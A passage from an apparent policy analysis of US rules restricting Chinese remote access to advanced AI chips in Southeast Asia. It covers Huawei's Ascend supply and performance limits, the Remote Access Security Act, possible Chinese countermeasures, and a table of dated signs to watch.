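- Huawei and several partners opened a 1-billion-yuan ($150 million) cluster in southern China in November to serve foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).
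- Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, and its cloud business was considering Ascend deployments in Latin America, as Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported in June.

None of this is a response to the rule. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reported the Korean plan in July, and Huawei set the date for the overseas cloud service in September. The cluster in southern China requires no Malaysian or Thai provider, because foreign customers use it remotely, the reverse of Chinese customers remotely using chips abroad.

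Supply is the main obstacle. In September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company couldn't meet demand in China and had no plan to expand fully abroad, only to supply limited volumes to some countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei had also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. The November rule tightens supply further for other Chinese designers, because foreign factories such as TSMC's now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to designers that BIS hasn't cleared.

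Chinese demand looks likely to absorb most of Huawei's output for years. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's AI chip market will reach $67 billion by 2030, with domestic companies supplying 86% of it, up from less than half in 2025. The Straits Times reports a Morgan Stanley figure of 646 billion yuan for 2030, or about $97 billion. The bank may have revised its forecast or counted different products. Both figures imply that Huawei can sell nearly all its output in China.

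Performance is the other obstacle. Tom's Hardware lists the 950DT at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against the B200's 4,500 trillion. A provider that had planned on 8,000 B200s would need about 36,000 of the Huawei chips to do the same arithmetic, and more electricity, which Malaysia could probably supply. Huawei plans to double the 950DT's speed with the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and to reach 7,200 trillion operations with the Ascend 980 in 2029. That would still be well below the 17,500 trillion of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation.

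If providers bought Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, Huawei would gain a foothold abroad, which would help Beijing's campaign to export Chinese technology. Those providers might also lose their chance of an Nvidia licence, though BIS hasn't said so. With fewer Nvidia chips in the region, there would be fewer to smuggle, though chips that a provider already owns and no longer wants could still be diverted.

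Chinese companies would gain almost nothing from Ascend chips installed abroad, because those chips would otherwise have gone to labs in China. Indian Defense News cites an estimate that remote data centres supply about 24% of China's total AI computing capacity, while Hutong Research puts the share at 30%. China appears to have 2.25 million H100e at home, so a 24% share implies that it rents about 710,000 H100e abroad. Replacing them would take about 1.4 million Ascend 950DTs, but US officials expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025.

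### What Washington and Beijing may do next

The Remote Access Security Act would change more than any licence decision. It would redefine exports to include remote access, so BIS could regulate cloud services directly, in the United States and abroad, and punish companies that broke the rules. The House passed it in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current Congress should adjourn before Christmas, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends, it will have to start again in the next one.

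The Act matters because the November rule may not survive a challenge in court. Fedasiuk says that in the mid-2000s Commerce considered controlling the provision of computing power, but that its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. If a court agreed and Congress hadn't acted, Chinese tenants could return to Southeast Asia, although the licence requirement for the five countries would probably stand.

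Tan gives several reasons to hesitate over the Act. Washington can use this leverage only once, so using it early leaves less for a more serious moment. The cost of checking tenants could also push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Supporters think cutting off rentals would leave Chinese companies with fewer alternatives, which would strengthen Washington's position in negotiations over licensed chip sales. That argument is weaker than it was in May, because Beijing has itself been holding back H200 imports.

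Other restrictions may arrive first. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (Okun and Viterale) counts four chip-security bills awaiting a vote in November. BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027. The Straits Times reports that analysts found several drafting errors, so BIS has reason to revise the rule. Providers in the region will presumably ask for a minimum order size, a clear application process and a list of approved companies like the UAE's.

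Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. Thailand starts from a harder position because, as Fedasiuk notes, the White House has said that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers there. BIS officials will have this in mind when they read a Thai application. Wihardja suggests that it would be useful for Indonesia to pass a dedicated export control law and for Thailand to put its existing framework into effect. Brazil's options are less clear, because BIS has made no comparable public case about smuggling through the country.

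On 17 November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, but it did not say what form they would take. In 2025 China answered wider US export controls by restricting rare earths, and Tan notes that China controls 93% of global magnet manufacturing.

Companies in the region may be easier targets. In May 2025 the same ministry warned that firms carrying out US restrictions on Huawei chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Okun and Viterale. If Beijing extended that reasoning to the November rule, a Malaysian provider that dropped Tencent to satisfy BIS could face legal trouble in China. A provider with no Chinese business would not face that risk, which would give American companies another advantage in the region.

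### Signs to watch

The dates below come from the rule and from companies' and governments' own plans where they exist. Thresholds without a fixed source are judgements, mostly based on the 1,000-GPU definition of a bulk order.

| Date | Sign | Development it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2027 | BIS has licensed at least one provider with large Chinese tenants | Steady licensing, with some Chinese access |
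| End of March 2027 | Huawei offers the Ascend 960DT outside China in the quarter it launches | Chinese chips |
| End of June 2027 | BIS has licensed a non-American buyer in Southeast Asia for 1,000 GPUs or more | Steady licensing |
| End of June 2027 | Firmus still has no GPUs for OpenAI in Malaysia, while American clouds keep receiving theirs | American building |
| End of 2027 | Malaysia's parliament has passed the data-centre bill, and operators report their GPUs | Steady licensing |
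| End of 2027 | Three unrelated local providers in one of the four countries have each taken delivery of 1,000 GPUs | Steady licensing |
| End of 2027 | Providers have ordered 10,000 GPUs for the Philippines, or BIS has added a sixth country | Orders moving |
| End of 2028 | A provider in Southeast Asia runs 10,000 Ascend chips, equal to about 5,000 H100s | Chinese chips |

The June 2027 date for a first licence assumes a wait about as long as Humain's. Nvidia may resume shipments well before then, but that would mean little by itself, because the first servers could all belong to Microsoft.
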